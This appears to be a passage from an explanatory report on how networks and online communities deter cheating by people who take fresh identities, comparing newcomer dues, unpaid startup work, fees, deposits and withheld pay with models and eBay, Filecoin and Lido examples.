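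In the present model, however, milder punishment doesn't lower the startup cost needed to deter a particular gain. An offender can either accept demotion, at cost D, or start a new identity, at cost K, and will choose whichever costs less, so the loss is the smaller of the two. To deter a gain of 20 when η is 2%, both D and K must be at least 43.9. Demotion is therefore more useful for lesser offences, where a ban would punish honest mistakes more than deterrence requires.

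### Cheating on arrival

Five unpaid startup periods give veterans a reason to behave, but someone who has just joined has much less to lose. If the network catches a newcomer cheating in the first unpaid period and bans them, they have to start again with five unpaid periods ahead of them. An honest newcomer would have had four left, so the ban sets the cheater back by only one period.

With no mistaken bans and *p* = 0.5, the largest gain that the threat of a ban deters is:

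| Stage | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| First unpaid period | 3.9 |
| Second | 7.9 |
| Third | 12.2 |
| Fourth | 16.7 |
| Fifth | 21.5 |
| Veteran | 21.5 |

A newcomer with a chance to gain 20 by cheating would therefore take it in any of the first four periods. This undermines the deterrence of veterans too. Someone who changed identity every period and cheated each time would gain 20 and spend 6 on the work. They would make 14 per period without ever being paid, while an honest veteran makes 4.

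Lengthening the startup period makes the problem slightly worse. The largest gain deterred in the first period is p × 10 × δ^L, which falls from 3.9 with five unpaid periods to 3.2 with nine. The reward for good behavior is further away, so each period of progress towards it is worth less. Qazi finds the same effect among providers on probation. If every stage pays the same low rate, each additional stage weakens the incentive to behave in the first one. Qazi's remedy is to give most of the pay rise immediately after the first successful audit. Applying this to newcomers, though, would also reduce the total pay they forgo, and with it K, the deterrent for veterans.

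The safer solution is to give newcomers no opportunity to do harm until the startup period is over. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) proposes this for volunteers who train a machine-learning model together on their own computers. In each round, the computers calculate small corrections to the model and the system combines them, so a malicious volunteer could spoil the model by sending false ones. Under the proposal, newcomers must calculate corrections honestly for many consecutive rounds before the system uses any of theirs. A newcomer who sends false corrections during this time wastes their own computing power but doesn't damage the model.

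This works because the system can check a newcomer's calculations without using them. It is harder to arrange when the work is useful only if somebody relies on it. A storage network can test a new machine with unimportant data or with extra copies of files kept elsewhere, but a new seller can't show that they deliver goods until a buyer has paid them. In that case, the designer can limit the size of early transactions. In the example, a newcomer's possible gain would have to stay below 3.9 in the first period and could then rise with the figures in the table.

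### Attackers who profit elsewhere

Some attackers don't want the future earnings that a ban takes away. A spy who runs a Tor relay, or someone a rival has hired to disrupt a network, may have no interest in participating honestly. V is irrelevant to these attackers, and they will keep buying identities as long as each one is worth more to them than it costs.

Suppose that such an attacker cheats every period until the ban. They certainly cheat once, they cheat a second time with probability 1 − p, a third time with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These add up to 1/p offences on average. Ignoring discounting, each identity therefore brings in g/p, and the attack is unprofitable only if

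K > g/p.

With a gain of 20 and *p* = 0.5, K must exceed 40, which is close to the 42.1 needed to deter a veteran. But gains outside the system can be much larger than anything the system pays. If the attacker makes 50 from each offence, K must exceed 100, but honest operators won't pay more than 80.

An unpaid startup period also costs these attackers less than it costs veterans, because the attackers lose only the cost of the work. Five unpaid periods at 6 each cost such an attacker 30, which is less than the 40 the identity will bring in. So a startup period long enough to deter veterans can still leave the attacker with a profit, even when the gain from each offence is the same.

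In the distributed training system, detection limits the damage each identity can do. In every round, randomly chosen computers repeat some of the others' calculations. With *m* checkers among *n* computers, the chance of catching a cheat is at least *m/n* per round, so each malicious computer can break the rules at most *n/m* times on average. With two checkers among 16 computers, this limit is eight times.

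*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* tested the system with 16 computers, seven of them malicious. In the main test, those seven behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds and then attacked in every round, and the system usually banned them all within another 150. With two checkers, the model quickly recovered its previous accuracy after every type of attack tested. But the banned computers could not return, because this version of the system had a fixed list of members. If they could return under new identities, the limit on damage would apply to each identity, and the total damage would depend on how many identities the attacker could obtain.

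Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, describe how an attacker could make a large profit outside the system. The attacker borrows money, buys enough stake to meet any entry requirement, and behaves well until they are in position. They also bet in another market that the system's currency will fall. Then they attack, the price drops, and the bet pays off. A membership fee doesn't prevent this if it is small compared with the value of the whole system.

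They conclude that a permissionless system can't rely on its members' self-interest. It must either identify its members, so that the police and courts can deal with them, or keep working when some of them act in ways that would lose money inside the system. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) offers some historical support, reporting that attackers' outside gains have often been large enough to exceed the lost rewards even if the currency had become worthless.

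Ford and Böhme describe their argument as a rough sketch, and it requires both an attack that visibly damages the system and a market where the attacker can bet against that system. A storage operator who deletes a few customers' files won't move any market price. The argument is therefore strong against relying on startup costs to protect a whole cryptocurrency, where breaking the system is worth a lot of money, but much weaker against using them to discourage everyday cheating.

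### Large thefts and departing participants

A ban can also fail to deter a veteran with no outside interests if a single theft is large enough. Even when K equals V, the threat of a ban can deter gains only up to δpV, which is 38 in the example, or 76 if the network detects every cheat. Someone who could steal 100 would do so and never come back, so the cost of a new identity would make no difference.

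Participants can become more dangerous as their reputation grows, because people trust them with more. A seller with hundreds of good ratings can take orders for expensive goods, collect the money and disappear. A startup cost can't prevent this, so the system has to limit how much one identity can steal at once. In the example, if the network catches an operator half the time, that operator should never be able to steal more than 38 at once.

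A ban also punishes every offence equally, so somebody who has decided to cheat may as well take as much as possible. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the same problem in criminal law, where a kidnapper may kill the victim if the punishment would be no worse. One answer is to punish small offences less, although this may encourage more of them. The other is to put more effort into catching the worst offenders, which a network could do by auditing large transactions more often, so that *p* rises with *g*.

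Deterrence also depends on how much participants care about the future. At the best possible K, the condition becomes δ ≥ g/(g + pv), or δ ≥ 0.91 in the example. An otherwise patient operator who has a 10% chance of leaving each period falls just below this threshold. For an operator with δ = 0.8, V is only 20 and the required K is 50.

The startup period keeps out many impatient people. With δ = 0.8, five unpaid periods require effort worth 20.2, while the honest earnings that follow are worth only 6.6 at the time of joining. Joining to cheat isn't worthwhile either, because an operator who cheated in every period after the startup period until caught could expect gains and pay worth 13.1. People who know they are impatient will therefore stay away, provided they can't do any harm on arrival.

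Participants who become impatient after joining are a bigger problem. A veteran whose disk is failing or who has found a better use for their time has already incurred the startup cost and has little to lose by cheating. If they know that this is their last period, a ban does them no harm and even the smallest gain is tempting. Friedman and Resnick avoid this by assuming that players don't know in advance when they will leave, but acknowledge that players who choose when to leave may cheat just beforehand. Similarly, Shapiro and Stiglitz find that firms with high staff turnover have to pay more, because a worker who expects to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm".

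Some people stay honest to the end, as about a third of the sellers did in the last round of Wibral's experiment, but a startup cost gives people who don't plan to return no reason to do so. Only something they would still lose after leaving, such as money the system has yet to pay them, can affect their decision.

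## Can strangers impose the cost without charging a fee?

The storage network in the last section could impose a startup cost because it controlled the operators' pay. People who trade collectable cards, play backgammon online or exchange advice about an illness deal with each other directly, and nobody can charge them for a name or hold back their earnings. They can still make a new name worth less than an old one by treating newcomers badly until those newcomers have a record. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They worked out how much bad treatment is needed and proved that, under their assumptions, a community with free names can't do much better.

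### A market where people make mistakes

Their model has M players. In each period, random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Two players who comply get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. A fraction α of the players then leaves and the same number of new players arrives, so people stay for 1/α periods on average. A public record shows what players have done under each name, and to whom. Before each period, anyone can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell them from a genuine newcomer.

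Players also have accidents. With a small probability ε, a player does the opposite of what they intended. For example, a losing backgammon player may drop out because of a bad connection, and the opponent may mistake this for bad sportsmanship. With the same probability, a player loses their name and has to start again as a newcomer. Without these losses, everybody would know how many newcomers to expect, and an extra one would reveal that somebody had changed names.

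Friedman and Resnick judge a set of rules by the average payoff per player per period. Each time a player cheats, the pair's total payoff falls by 1, whatever the other player does, so this average is 1 minus the share of players who cheat.

If names were permanent, punishing known offenders would be enough to deter cheating. Under the rule described earlier, players cheat only against somebody who broke the rule in the previous period. An offender gains 1 but can expect to lose 2(1 − α)(1 − 2ε) in the next period, where α is the share of players who leave each period and ε is the share of actions that go wrong. Even when α is 30% and ε is 10%, the expected loss is 1.12, which is more than the gain. The average payoff is at least 1 − 2ε, or 0.98 when ε is 1%.

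When names are free, the same rule punishes only people who forget to change theirs.

A grim trigger, the rule from the first section under which one act of cheating makes everybody cheat forever, works as long as there are no accidents. With α = 0.1, a player who cheats gains 1 but loses an average of nine further periods of cooperation worth 1 each. But if 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 is free of mistakes, so the long-run average payoff is zero. A malicious player could also trigger the collapse on purpose, and Friedman and Resnick find it hard to imagine that nobody would do so for fun. A milder version, in which everybody cheats for a fixed number of periods and then forgives, works if most periods are free of mistakes. In a large market most periods contain a mistake, so a new punishment would begin soon after the last one ended.

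### Paying dues

The dues-paying rule rewards good records instead of punishing bad ones. Two newcomers comply with each other, and so do two veterans in good standing. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer complies and the veteran cheats with probability *d*. A newcomer who follows the rule for one period becomes a veteran. Anyone who breaks the rule can expect every later partner to cheat them, so they do better to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

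A single public random number decides whether veterans collect dues by cheating newcomers in a given period, so anyone can check afterwards whether a veteran who cheated was following the rule. If each veteran tossed a private coin instead, they would all have a reason to report that it came up "cheat", because cheating a newcomer adds 1 to the veteran's payoff.

To find the smallest *d* that works, suppose that the market is large and mistakes are very rare. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1. With probability 1 − α they are still in the market next period, now as a newcomer, and with probability *d* it is a period in which veterans collect. They then meet one of two kinds of partner:

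- With probability 1 − α the partner is a veteran, who cheats them. They get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2.
- With probability α the partner is another newcomer. They get 1 by complying, but as a veteran they would have got 2 by cheating, so they lose 1.

The expected loss is (1 − α) × *d* × [2(1 − α) + α], which simplifies to (1 − α)(2 − α)*d*. It has to be at least 1, so

d = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

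With α = 0.1, *d* is 0.585. Mistakes raise it slightly. With 1,000 players and a 1% error rate, the exact formula gives 0.600.

The startup cost K in this market is how much better off a participant is starting a period as a veteran than as a newcomer. It equals 1/(1 − α), or 1.11, which is the amount the condition in the last section requires when the gain from cheating is 1, detection is certain and δ = 0.9. Anyone who takes a new name bears this cost, even though no one charges a fee.

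The rule also gives newcomers a reason to accept their treatment. A newcomer who expects a veteran to cheat could cheat too and get 0 instead of −1, but would then be treated as a newcomer again next period. The gain is 1, and the expected loss is also 1. In the storage example, newcomers had little to lose in their first unpaid period because full pay was several periods away. Here newcomers become veterans after one period, so they have as much to lose as anyone.

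The cost to the community follows from counting the cheats. A share α(1 − α) of players are veterans facing a newcomer, and they cheat with probability *d*, so the share of players who cheat is α/(2 − α). The average payoff is therefore

1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share leaving each period (α) | Average stay, in periods | Chance that veterans collect (d) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.508 | 0.995 |
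| 5% | 20 | 0.540 | 0.974 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.585 | 0.947 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.694 | 0.889 |

With permanent names the average would be 1 at every level of turnover. At α = 0.1, the community therefore loses about 5% of what it could have had because names are free. If veterans cheated every newcomer they met, the average would drop further, to 0.91, for no extra benefit.

A newcomer at α = 0.1 can expect to lose 1.05 in the first period and to recover half of that later, as a veteran, by cheating other newcomers. Newcomers never recover the rest, because a veteran who cheats gains only 1 while the newcomer loses 2.

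Friedman and Resnick give examples of dues outside the model. New members of a fraternity do chores or put up with humiliation. A seller on eBay may wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When people trade cards for the game Magic, someone with no reputation has to mail their card to a veteran trader first and hope that the veteran sends one back.

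Distrust can do more damage where newcomers need help immediately. In one case that Friedman and Resnick cite, a girl who said she was 15 spent months deceiving an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Many parents stopped posting. Those who stayed agreed to let a coordinator verify that they had premature babies, and the suspicion discouraged some honest newcomers.

### Why other rules do little better

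It seems wasteful to make genuine newcomers pay for what other people might have done. A community could instead waive dues after any period in which nobody cheated, or raise them when there had been a lot of cheating, so that more of the burden fell on players who had just changed names. Friedman and Resnick show that such refinements can help, but only slightly. In a large market with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium has a noticeably higher average payoff than the dues-paying rule. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.)

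Their proof first shows that keeping a name must be worth at least 1/(1 − α) more than starting again, because a newcomer who complies in the first period gives up a gain of 1. Veterans must have this advantage routinely, because mistreating newcomers only after somebody has cheated wouldn't deter enough of them from cheating. With 1,000 players and a 1% error rate, about ten actions go wrong in a typical period, and seven or thirteen would be unremarkable, so one more act of cheating barely changes how newcomers are treated afterwards. A rule could make a few particular players' mistakes trigger a general punishment, but it can't do so for a substantial share of newcomers, because with so many accidents, each newcomer's action would have little effect on whether the punishment occurs.

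The other half of the proof looks for the cheapest way to create that gap. Any act of cheating costs the community 1 in total, but its effect on the two groups depends on who cheats whom:

| | Newcomers' total | Veterans' total |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran cheats newcomer | −2 | +1 |
| Newcomer cheats newcomer | −1 | 0 |
| Veteran cheats veteran | 0 | −1 |
| Newcomer cheats veteran | +1 | −2 |

When a veteran cheats a newcomer, newcomers lose twice as much as the community does, and veterans gain. No other behavior widens the gap between veterans' and newcomers' payoffs with so little loss to the community, and cheating a veteran narrows it. The community could also let newcomers cheat in their first period, which would remove the need to reward them for complying. At α = 0.1, the community would then lose 1 per newcomer, compared with 0.53 under the dues-paying rule. So in any equilibrium that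 does about as well as the dues-paying rule, almost all the cheating must be by veterans against newcomers.

The theorem doesn't cover a small group whose members almost never make mistakes. If mistakes become rare faster than the population grows, most periods have none, and a single act of cheating stands out enough for everyone to respond. Friedman and Resnick assumed the opposite because they expected online communities to be large enough for something to go wrong in every period. They also discuss changing the game by charging for names or certifying one name per person.

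### Where the assumptions matter

The proofs require α to be below 0.3. When players leave sooner, they have less to lose in later periods, so veterans have to cheat newcomers more often to deter misconduct. The formula for *d* reaches 1 when about 38% of players leave each period. Above that rate, one period of dues would not deter anyone, even if veterans cheated every newcomer they met.

Players in the model also leave without warning, for outside reasons. Dues, like any other startup cost, can't deter someone who knows this is their last period.

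The model depends mostly on a public record that is complete and always correct. Friedman and Resnick set aside where such a record would come from. They mention that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave deserved negative comments, apparently because people feared getting one in return. False praise does more direct damage. Feldman and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network in which cheats vouched for each other, each claiming to have received 100 services from every accomplice it met. When players relied on a shared record that counted these claims without checking them, cooperation broke down in networks of every size. It survived when players counted only service that they could trace back to themselves through a chain of earlier services.

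The record also has to show why somebody cheated. Veterans must lose their good reputation for cheating each other, but not for cheating newcomers to collect dues.

The model also gives each player one name at a time and doesn't let them choose whom they meet. If players could hold two names and choose whom they meet, they could use a new name to pay dues to their old one. They would lose 1 under the new name and gain 2 under the old one, so the dues would leave them 1 ahead with a second veteran name instead of imposing a cost.

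Finally, all players in the model have the same payoffs. If some people gain far more from cheating than others, dues high enough to deter them may also keep out honest people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick expect that the best compromise would often exclude some honest people and still fail to deter those who gain most from cheating.

### Starting small and giving gifts

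A community with no public record can still impose a startup cost if people form lasting relationships. In *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, Ghosh and Ray model strangers who meet at random, know nothing about each other's past, and decide after each period whether to stay together. A new relationship begins with a testing phase, and full cooperation follows only if both partners pass. Kranton (1996) and Watson (1999) describe similar relationships, and in Watson's the partners begin with low stakes and raise them gradually. Someone who cheats an established partner has to go back to low stakes with a stranger, which deters cheating in the same way as a startup cost for a new name.

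Two honest strangers would both rather skip the test, but if everyone did that, a cheat could leave one good relationship and go straight into another. Ghosh and Ray solve this by assuming that some people are too short-sighted ever to cooperate. The presence of these people makes it risky to trust a stranger fully at once, so testing is in each partner's own interest, and cooperation becomes possible among everyone else.

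*Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997) uses an evolutionary model to show that costly gifts can serve the same purpose. If new partners always begin by giving each other something expensive, changing partners is expensive too. The model also predicts that the gifts will tend to be of little use. Suppose each partner spends 10 on a gift. If the recipients value the gifts at 10, the two gifts cancel out and starting a new relationship is free. If the recipients have no use for them, each partner loses 10 and would lose it again with a new partner, so both have a reason to make the relationship last.

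Friedman and Resnick find these arrangements less efficient than dues because both partners lose something and neither benefits. Suppose newcomers went through a period of low-stakes dealings that benefited nobody. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs and α = 0.1, each newcomer would have to forgo 1.11 to make changing names unattractive. The average payoff would fall to 0.889, compared with 0.947 under the dues-paying rule. It would fall further if veterans also lost something by dealing with newcomers at low stakes. With dues, part of what the newcomer loses goes to a veteran, which reduces the waste and makes being a veteran more attractive.

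This advantage depends on the public record. When a relationship breaks up in the models of Ghosh and Ray, Kranton, and Watson, both the honest partner and the cheat must start again, because nobody else knows who was at fault. In Friedman and Resnick's market, veterans keep their reputations whatever their partners do, so they can ask newcomers for dues. If records are poor, starting small may be the only option.

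People can also avoid strangers altogether. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* compares fixed partnerships with dealings across a whole community, assuming that the wider dealings are more productive. People do better dealing with the whole community if mistakes are rare and there is little to gain by cheating. Otherwise, they do better staying with their existing partners.

### How often to help a stranger

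File-sharing networks raise a similar problem, since users choose whether to serve a stranger who asks for a file. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, study populations in which successful strategies spread. They begin with tit-for-tat, which complies at first and then copies whatever the partner did last. A whitewasher who cheats and takes a new name after every encounter is always treated as a stranger, so tit-for-tat complies every time. Trusting strangers only some of the time doesn't help, because in a population of players who do this, whitewashers do better than those players at any probability of trust above zero.

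Tit-for-tat can resist these whitewashers if each new name costs more than (T − R)/w, where T is the payoff from cheating a partner who complies, R is the payoff when both comply, and w is the discount factor. With T = 2, R = 1 and w = 0.9, this threshold is again 1.11. Mistreating newcomers imposes the same cost as charging for names.

Feldman and Chuang then add a shared record. In each round a donor can give up *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. Helping earns the donor a good score, and refusing earns a bad one. Discriminating players help those with good scores and help strangers with probability *s*. If half of the players start with good scores, discriminating players can drive out whitewashers only if *s* is below one half, and sometimes it must be lower still. Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is *s*(b − c)/2, which is less than half the payoff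 under full cooperation because *s* is below one half.

That is a far larger loss than the 5% in Friedman and Resnick's market. Much of the difference probably comes from how players are scored. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a player who turns away a stranger gets a bad score, even though refusing strangers keeps whitewashers out. Others then refuse that player and get bad scores in turn. When *s* is one half, half of the discriminating players end up with bad scores, although all of them follow the same rule. In Friedman and Resnick's market, collecting dues doesn't damage a veteran's record. A community that wants its members to be wary of strangers therefore shouldn't give them bad scores for refusing strangers.

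Feldman and colleagues looked for a policy that would be strict with strangers only when necessary. Cooperation in their simulated network collapsed when generous players trusted all strangers. Refusing all strangers worked if everybody shared records, because whitewashers always looked like strangers and got nothing. It failed when players knew only how others had treated them, because honest players refused each other at the first meeting and never began cooperating. In other simulations it failed even with shared records, unless some players began by helping everyone.

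Under their alternative, players treat strangers as recent strangers have behaved. Each player keeps a ratio *r* of services strangers have provided to services they have consumed, and helps the next stranger with probability *r*. Players can't count refusals, because a user who ignores a request looks the same as one who doesn't have the file. To keep the ratio up to date, the player treats it as a summary of ten services before each update. At *r* = 1, those are five provided and five consumed, so if a stranger consumes another, *r* falls to 5/6. After strangers consume five in a row, *r* is 0.45, and after ten it is 0.24. If a stranger then provides one service, *r* rises to 0.36.

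With shared records, this policy did as well as refusing all strangers, as long as fewer than about 10% of players left each round. With private records, it did much better than refusing them, because honest players helped each other often enough to get cooperation going. Feldman and colleagues concluded that it was the best of the three policies and could nearly eliminate whitewashing without a fee or a central authority.

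This is compatible with the theorem that communities with free names must routinely mistreat newcomers. Friedman and Resnick asked when no individual could gain by cheating, whereas players in the simulations switched strategies only occasionally, after learning that another strategy was earning more. When strangers have been behaving well, players help them freely, so the first few whitewashers can gain until the ratios fall. The policy makes whitewashing unprofitable once it is common, which may be enough to stop it spreading. Genuine newcomers who arrive just after the first whitewashers also get less help.

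*Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, by Feldman and Chuang, describes another model, in which users differ in generosity. Each user contributes if their generosity outweighs the cost of contributing, which falls as more people contribute. If people are too selfish on average, the network collapses. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, by Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006), found that penalizing everyone who joins is effective in many situations, and that performance suffers significantly only when turnover is high. Friedman and Resnick's formula shows the same pattern, with a loss of 0.5% when 1% of players leave each period and 11% when 20% do.

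### The discount on new eBay sellers

If buyers impose dues on new sellers, a seller with no record should earn less than an established one for the same goods. Earlier studies of eBay mostly found that sellers with better ratings did better, but those sellers may also have written better descriptions or answered questions faster. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) removed most of these differences by having one person sell under both an established identity and new ones. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in vintage postcards and had a rating above 2,000 with a single negative comment. He created seven new seller identities, prepared pairs of similar lots, and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his established identity and which under a new one.

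The experiment lasted twelve weeks and produced 198 usable pairs. Most lots started at around $10. Swanson sold 63% of them under his established name and 56% under the new ones. Accounting for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The evidence for a difference is moderate (p = 0.044 in a one-sided test), and the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate rose to about 19% when they treated a sale at the minimum price as evidence only that no second bidder would have paid that much.

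Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers rather than the public rating. People who had previously left feedback for Swanson accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established name and 11% of the bidding on the new ones. A cautious reading is that buyers did penalize new sellers, but perhaps by less than 8%.

If a new seller's postcard sells for $1.23 less, the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses, so dues paid through a lower price waste nothing. In the model, a veteran who cheats a newcomer in the prisoner's dilemma gains only half of what the newcomer loses. The waste on eBay comes from lots that didn't sell under a new name but would have sold under an established one.

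It is harder to judge whether the dues were large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a seller takes $15 for a lot, never sends it, and starts again under a new name. At a discount of $1.23 a sale, the seller would need at least 12 later sales to lose as much as the theft brought in, even if the buyer always reported it. The discount may well last that long, because the new identities collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings during the experiment with no measurable improvement in what buyers would pay them. For a seller who kept one buyer's $400 for golf clubs, the same percentage discount would also have to last about 12 sales, but making 12 honest sales at that price takes far more stock. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the premium is the right size, because they don't know how much sellers could make by cheating or how long it takes to build a strong reputation.

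Each buyer offers a stranger less because the stranger might be dishonest, not to deter misconduct, so the total discount may be too small to keep sellers honest, as it was in Wibral's experiment. In Friedman and Resnick's market, the rule prevents veterans from being lenient with newcomers, because a veteran who fails to collect dues forgoes a gain of 1 and loses their good standing.

A second experiment on eBay tested whether bad ratings hurt new sellers. Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new identities, left each one or two negative comments, and compared them with new identities that had only positive ones. The sellers with negative comments sold 14 of 35 lots and the others sold 16, and prices showed no clear difference. The researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score on the listing, which hardly differed, and never opened the page with the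 comments. The sample was small, but if buyers do ignore early complaints, a new seller can cheat a few customers without changing names.

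## Should newcomers do unpaid work, pay a fee, post a deposit or wait for their pay?

A network that controls entry or pay can impose a startup cost in more ways than strangers who trade directly can. It can require newcomers to do unpaid work, charge them a fee, hold a deposit, or hold back part of their earnings. These methods can impose the same loss on a cheat while differing greatly in how much they cost honest participants.

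### What honest participants lose

In the earlier example, a storage network pays operators 10 per period for work that costs them 6. An operator can gain 20 by cheating, and the network catches half of cheaters. A fee would have to be at least 42.1 to deter cheating, and every honest newcomer would pay it in full. Five unpaid periods would cost a newcomer 45.2.

A deposit can be slightly smaller. The network confiscates it in the period of the offence, so the loss is not discounted, and a deposit of 20/0.5 = 40 is enough even if the cheat can return at once by posting another 40. Honest operators get the money back when they leave and lose only its use in the meantime. Suppose money earns 1% per period elsewhere and operators have a 4% chance of leaving each period, which together give the δ of 0.95 used so far. The deposit then costs an honest newcomer about 8, a fifth of the amount posted.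 This saving depends on why operators discount the future. If they never leave and are simply impatient, locking up 40 for good costs them 40, the same as a fee of that size.

Deposits can also deter cheating that bans can't. When the network caught only a quarter of cheats, no startup cost was enough, because a ban can't take away more than the identity is worth. A deposit of 80 would be enough, and would cost an honest operator about 16. It also deters an operator who is about to leave, provided the network holds the money long enough for audits to find any damage.

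Withheld pay is a deposit that the network collects gradually. Newcomers don't need cash to join, but they start with nothing at stake. If the network withholds all pay for the first four periods, a newcomer who cheats in the first period has at most 10 to lose.

| | An honest participant loses | A caught cheat loses | Where the cost goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Computing time | The same again, to return | Nobody gets it |
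| Unpaid useful work | Pay during the startup period | The same again, to return | The network saves on pay |
| Fee | The fee | The same again, to return | Whoever collects it |
| Deposit | Use of the money | The deposit | Back to honest participants |
| Withheld pay | Use of the money | The balance so far | Back to honest participants |

Unpaid work is wasteful only if nobody needs the results. An operator who stores real files without pay saves the network exactly the amount they forgo. But a network that gives newcomers only spare copies, so that they can't do harm, also gets little from their work.

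A fee does not deter anyone who receives it. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a system for voting on software changes in which each identity must make a Bitcoin payment to a community treasury. Registrations expire after a set period, so many identities are expensive to maintain as well as to create. The prototype never spends the money. If it did, an attacker who controlled half of the treasury would in effect get identities at half price. Destroying the fee would avoid this problem.

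### Who decides that somebody cheated

A startup cost deters only people who expect somebody to notice their misconduct and refuse to deal with them. The members of a network don't have to agree on whom to refuse. Each can keep a separate blacklist, so an honest participant whom one member wrongly rejects can still deal with the others. Puzzles require especially little judgment because anyone can check a solution in one step and nobody has to decide later whether to return a deposit.

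Confiscating a deposit requires a single decision that binds everyone, and mistakes cost honest operators money. Suppose the network in the example confiscates an honest operator's deposit by mistake in 5% of periods. Cheating then raises the chance of confiscation by only 45 percentage points, so the deposit has to rise to 44.4. Mistakes cost honest operators 2.2 per period, more than half of their profit of 4. They would still take part because they don't pay anything outright when they join, whereas no startup cost worked at that error rate. At an error rate of 10%, the deposit would have to be 50 and mistakes would cost 5 per period, so honest operators would leave.

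Some networks can confiscate deposits without human judgment. The storage network Filecoin regularly challenges providers to prove that they still have the data. According to Filecoin's *FIL collateral*, a provider who doesn't answer within 30 minutes loses part of the deposit. But the proof can't show whether the provider sends customers their files on request, so this kind of confiscation punishes only some kinds of cheating.

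Lido, a service that stakes cryptocurrency on Ethereum through independent operators, has a slower procedure for some violations. Under Lido's *Penalties*, a report locks part of the operator's deposit, or bond, equal to the assessed loss plus a fine. The operator can pay that amount or dispute the report, and Lido destroys the locked money only if a further procedure confirms the report. Both Lido and Filecoin destroy confiscated money in such cases. The money therefore can't compensate victims, but nobody collects a reward for finding an honest operator guilty.

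### Mining charges for influence

Bitcoin's miners also solve puzzles, but their work doesn't give value to a name. They compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record. Verlaan and Pouwelse explain that a miner's influence depends on computational effort, not on the number of accounts. A miner with 1% of the computing power can expect to add 1% of the blocks, whether they use one key or a thousand.

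Extra keys don't give a miner more computing power, so a Sybil attack is pointless, but banning a key also has little effect. If everyone agreed to blacklist a miner's key, the miner could direct rewards to a new one and keep mining with the same machines at the same speed. The startup cost K of the new key is practically zero. In Storj, by contrast, a newcomer solves a puzzle to join, and the solution is valid for only one identity.

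Bitcoin can punish some misconduct without knowing who did it. If a miner produces an invalid block, other participants ignore it, and the miner has wasted the electricity spent on it. But this doesn't punish misconduct that leaves the block valid, such as refusing to include a particular person's transactions.

Ethereum uses proof of stake, which ties influence to currency that participants lock up. Splitting the currency among several keys doesn't increase its owner's chance of being chosen to add a block. The system can confiscate this currency, unlike a miner's machines, and the owner can't recover it by creating a new key.

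When everyone is supposed to have one vote, there is no such resource to charge for, so Verlaan and Pouwelse charge for each identity instead.

Extra identities can cause harm even when they earn their owner nothing. A Filecoin provider's chance of earning a reward depends on how much storage they supply, so extra identities bring no extra rewards. But creating them was nearly free, and Filecoin Foundation's *Announcing the Filecoin Network v27 Golden Week Upgrade* (2025) reports that bad actors created thousands of fake providers, which congested the network and made updates more expensive for everyone. Since September 24, 2025, each new provider identity has required a deposit of about 4 FIL, Filecoin's currency. A draft of the rule, *Update fip-0077.md specification*, would have locked the deposit for 180 days, so the cost would mainly have been losing the use of the money during that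 time.

### Combining a deposit with lower pay

Qazi models a network that can take a cheating provider's deposit and reduce its future pay. Each provider posts a deposit S. In every period, it serves customers honestly or cheats, knowing things the network can't observe, such as the condition of its hardware. An audit then produces a pass or a fail.

After a fail, the network confiscates a fraction λ of the deposit and puts the provider on probation at lower pay. Providers must also refill the deposit before working again. Probation can have several tiers. Each pass moves the provider up one tier and eventually back to good standing, while another fail sends them back to the bottom. Software carries out the punishments automatically, so providers have no reason to expect leniency.

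Let Φ be the difference between what a provider's future is worth after a pass and after a fail, measured from the next period. A fail therefore costs λS + δΦ. If cheating brings a gain of *g* and raises the chance of failing from η to *p*, it doesn't pay when

(p − η)(λS + δΦ) ≥ g.

Dividing by p − η gives the ratio introduced earlier, g/(p − η). Qazi calls its largest value the deterrence ratio, Γ. The network therefore needs

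λS + δΦ ≥ Γ

at every tier. Without a deposit, and with K in place of Φ, this is the earlier condition for a startup cost.

Qazi shows that a single probation tier is the cheapest arrangement, and it makes Φ easy to calculate. Whether a provider is on probation or in good standing now, it will be in good standing next period if it passes and on probation if it fails. The two statuses differ only in this period's pay, so Φ is the gap between the two pay rates.

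In Qazi's example, Γ is 20, and providers can post a deposit of at most 10 and lose all of it after a fail. The pay gap must make up the remaining 10. Because the loss of pay comes one period later and δ is 0.95, the gap must be 10/0.95, or about 10.53.

Pay on probation has to be high enough to keep honest providers in the network. Their work costs 10, and they could earn 2 elsewhere. Each period, they also lose 10% of the deposit's value because the money is locked, and another 5% on average because they fail 5% of audits. With a deposit of 10, pay on probation must therefore be at least 12 + 0.15 × 10 = 13.5, which puts pay in good standing at 24.0.

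The same figures show how much a deposit saves if providers can afford different amounts:

| Deposit | Pay on probation | Pay in good standing | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
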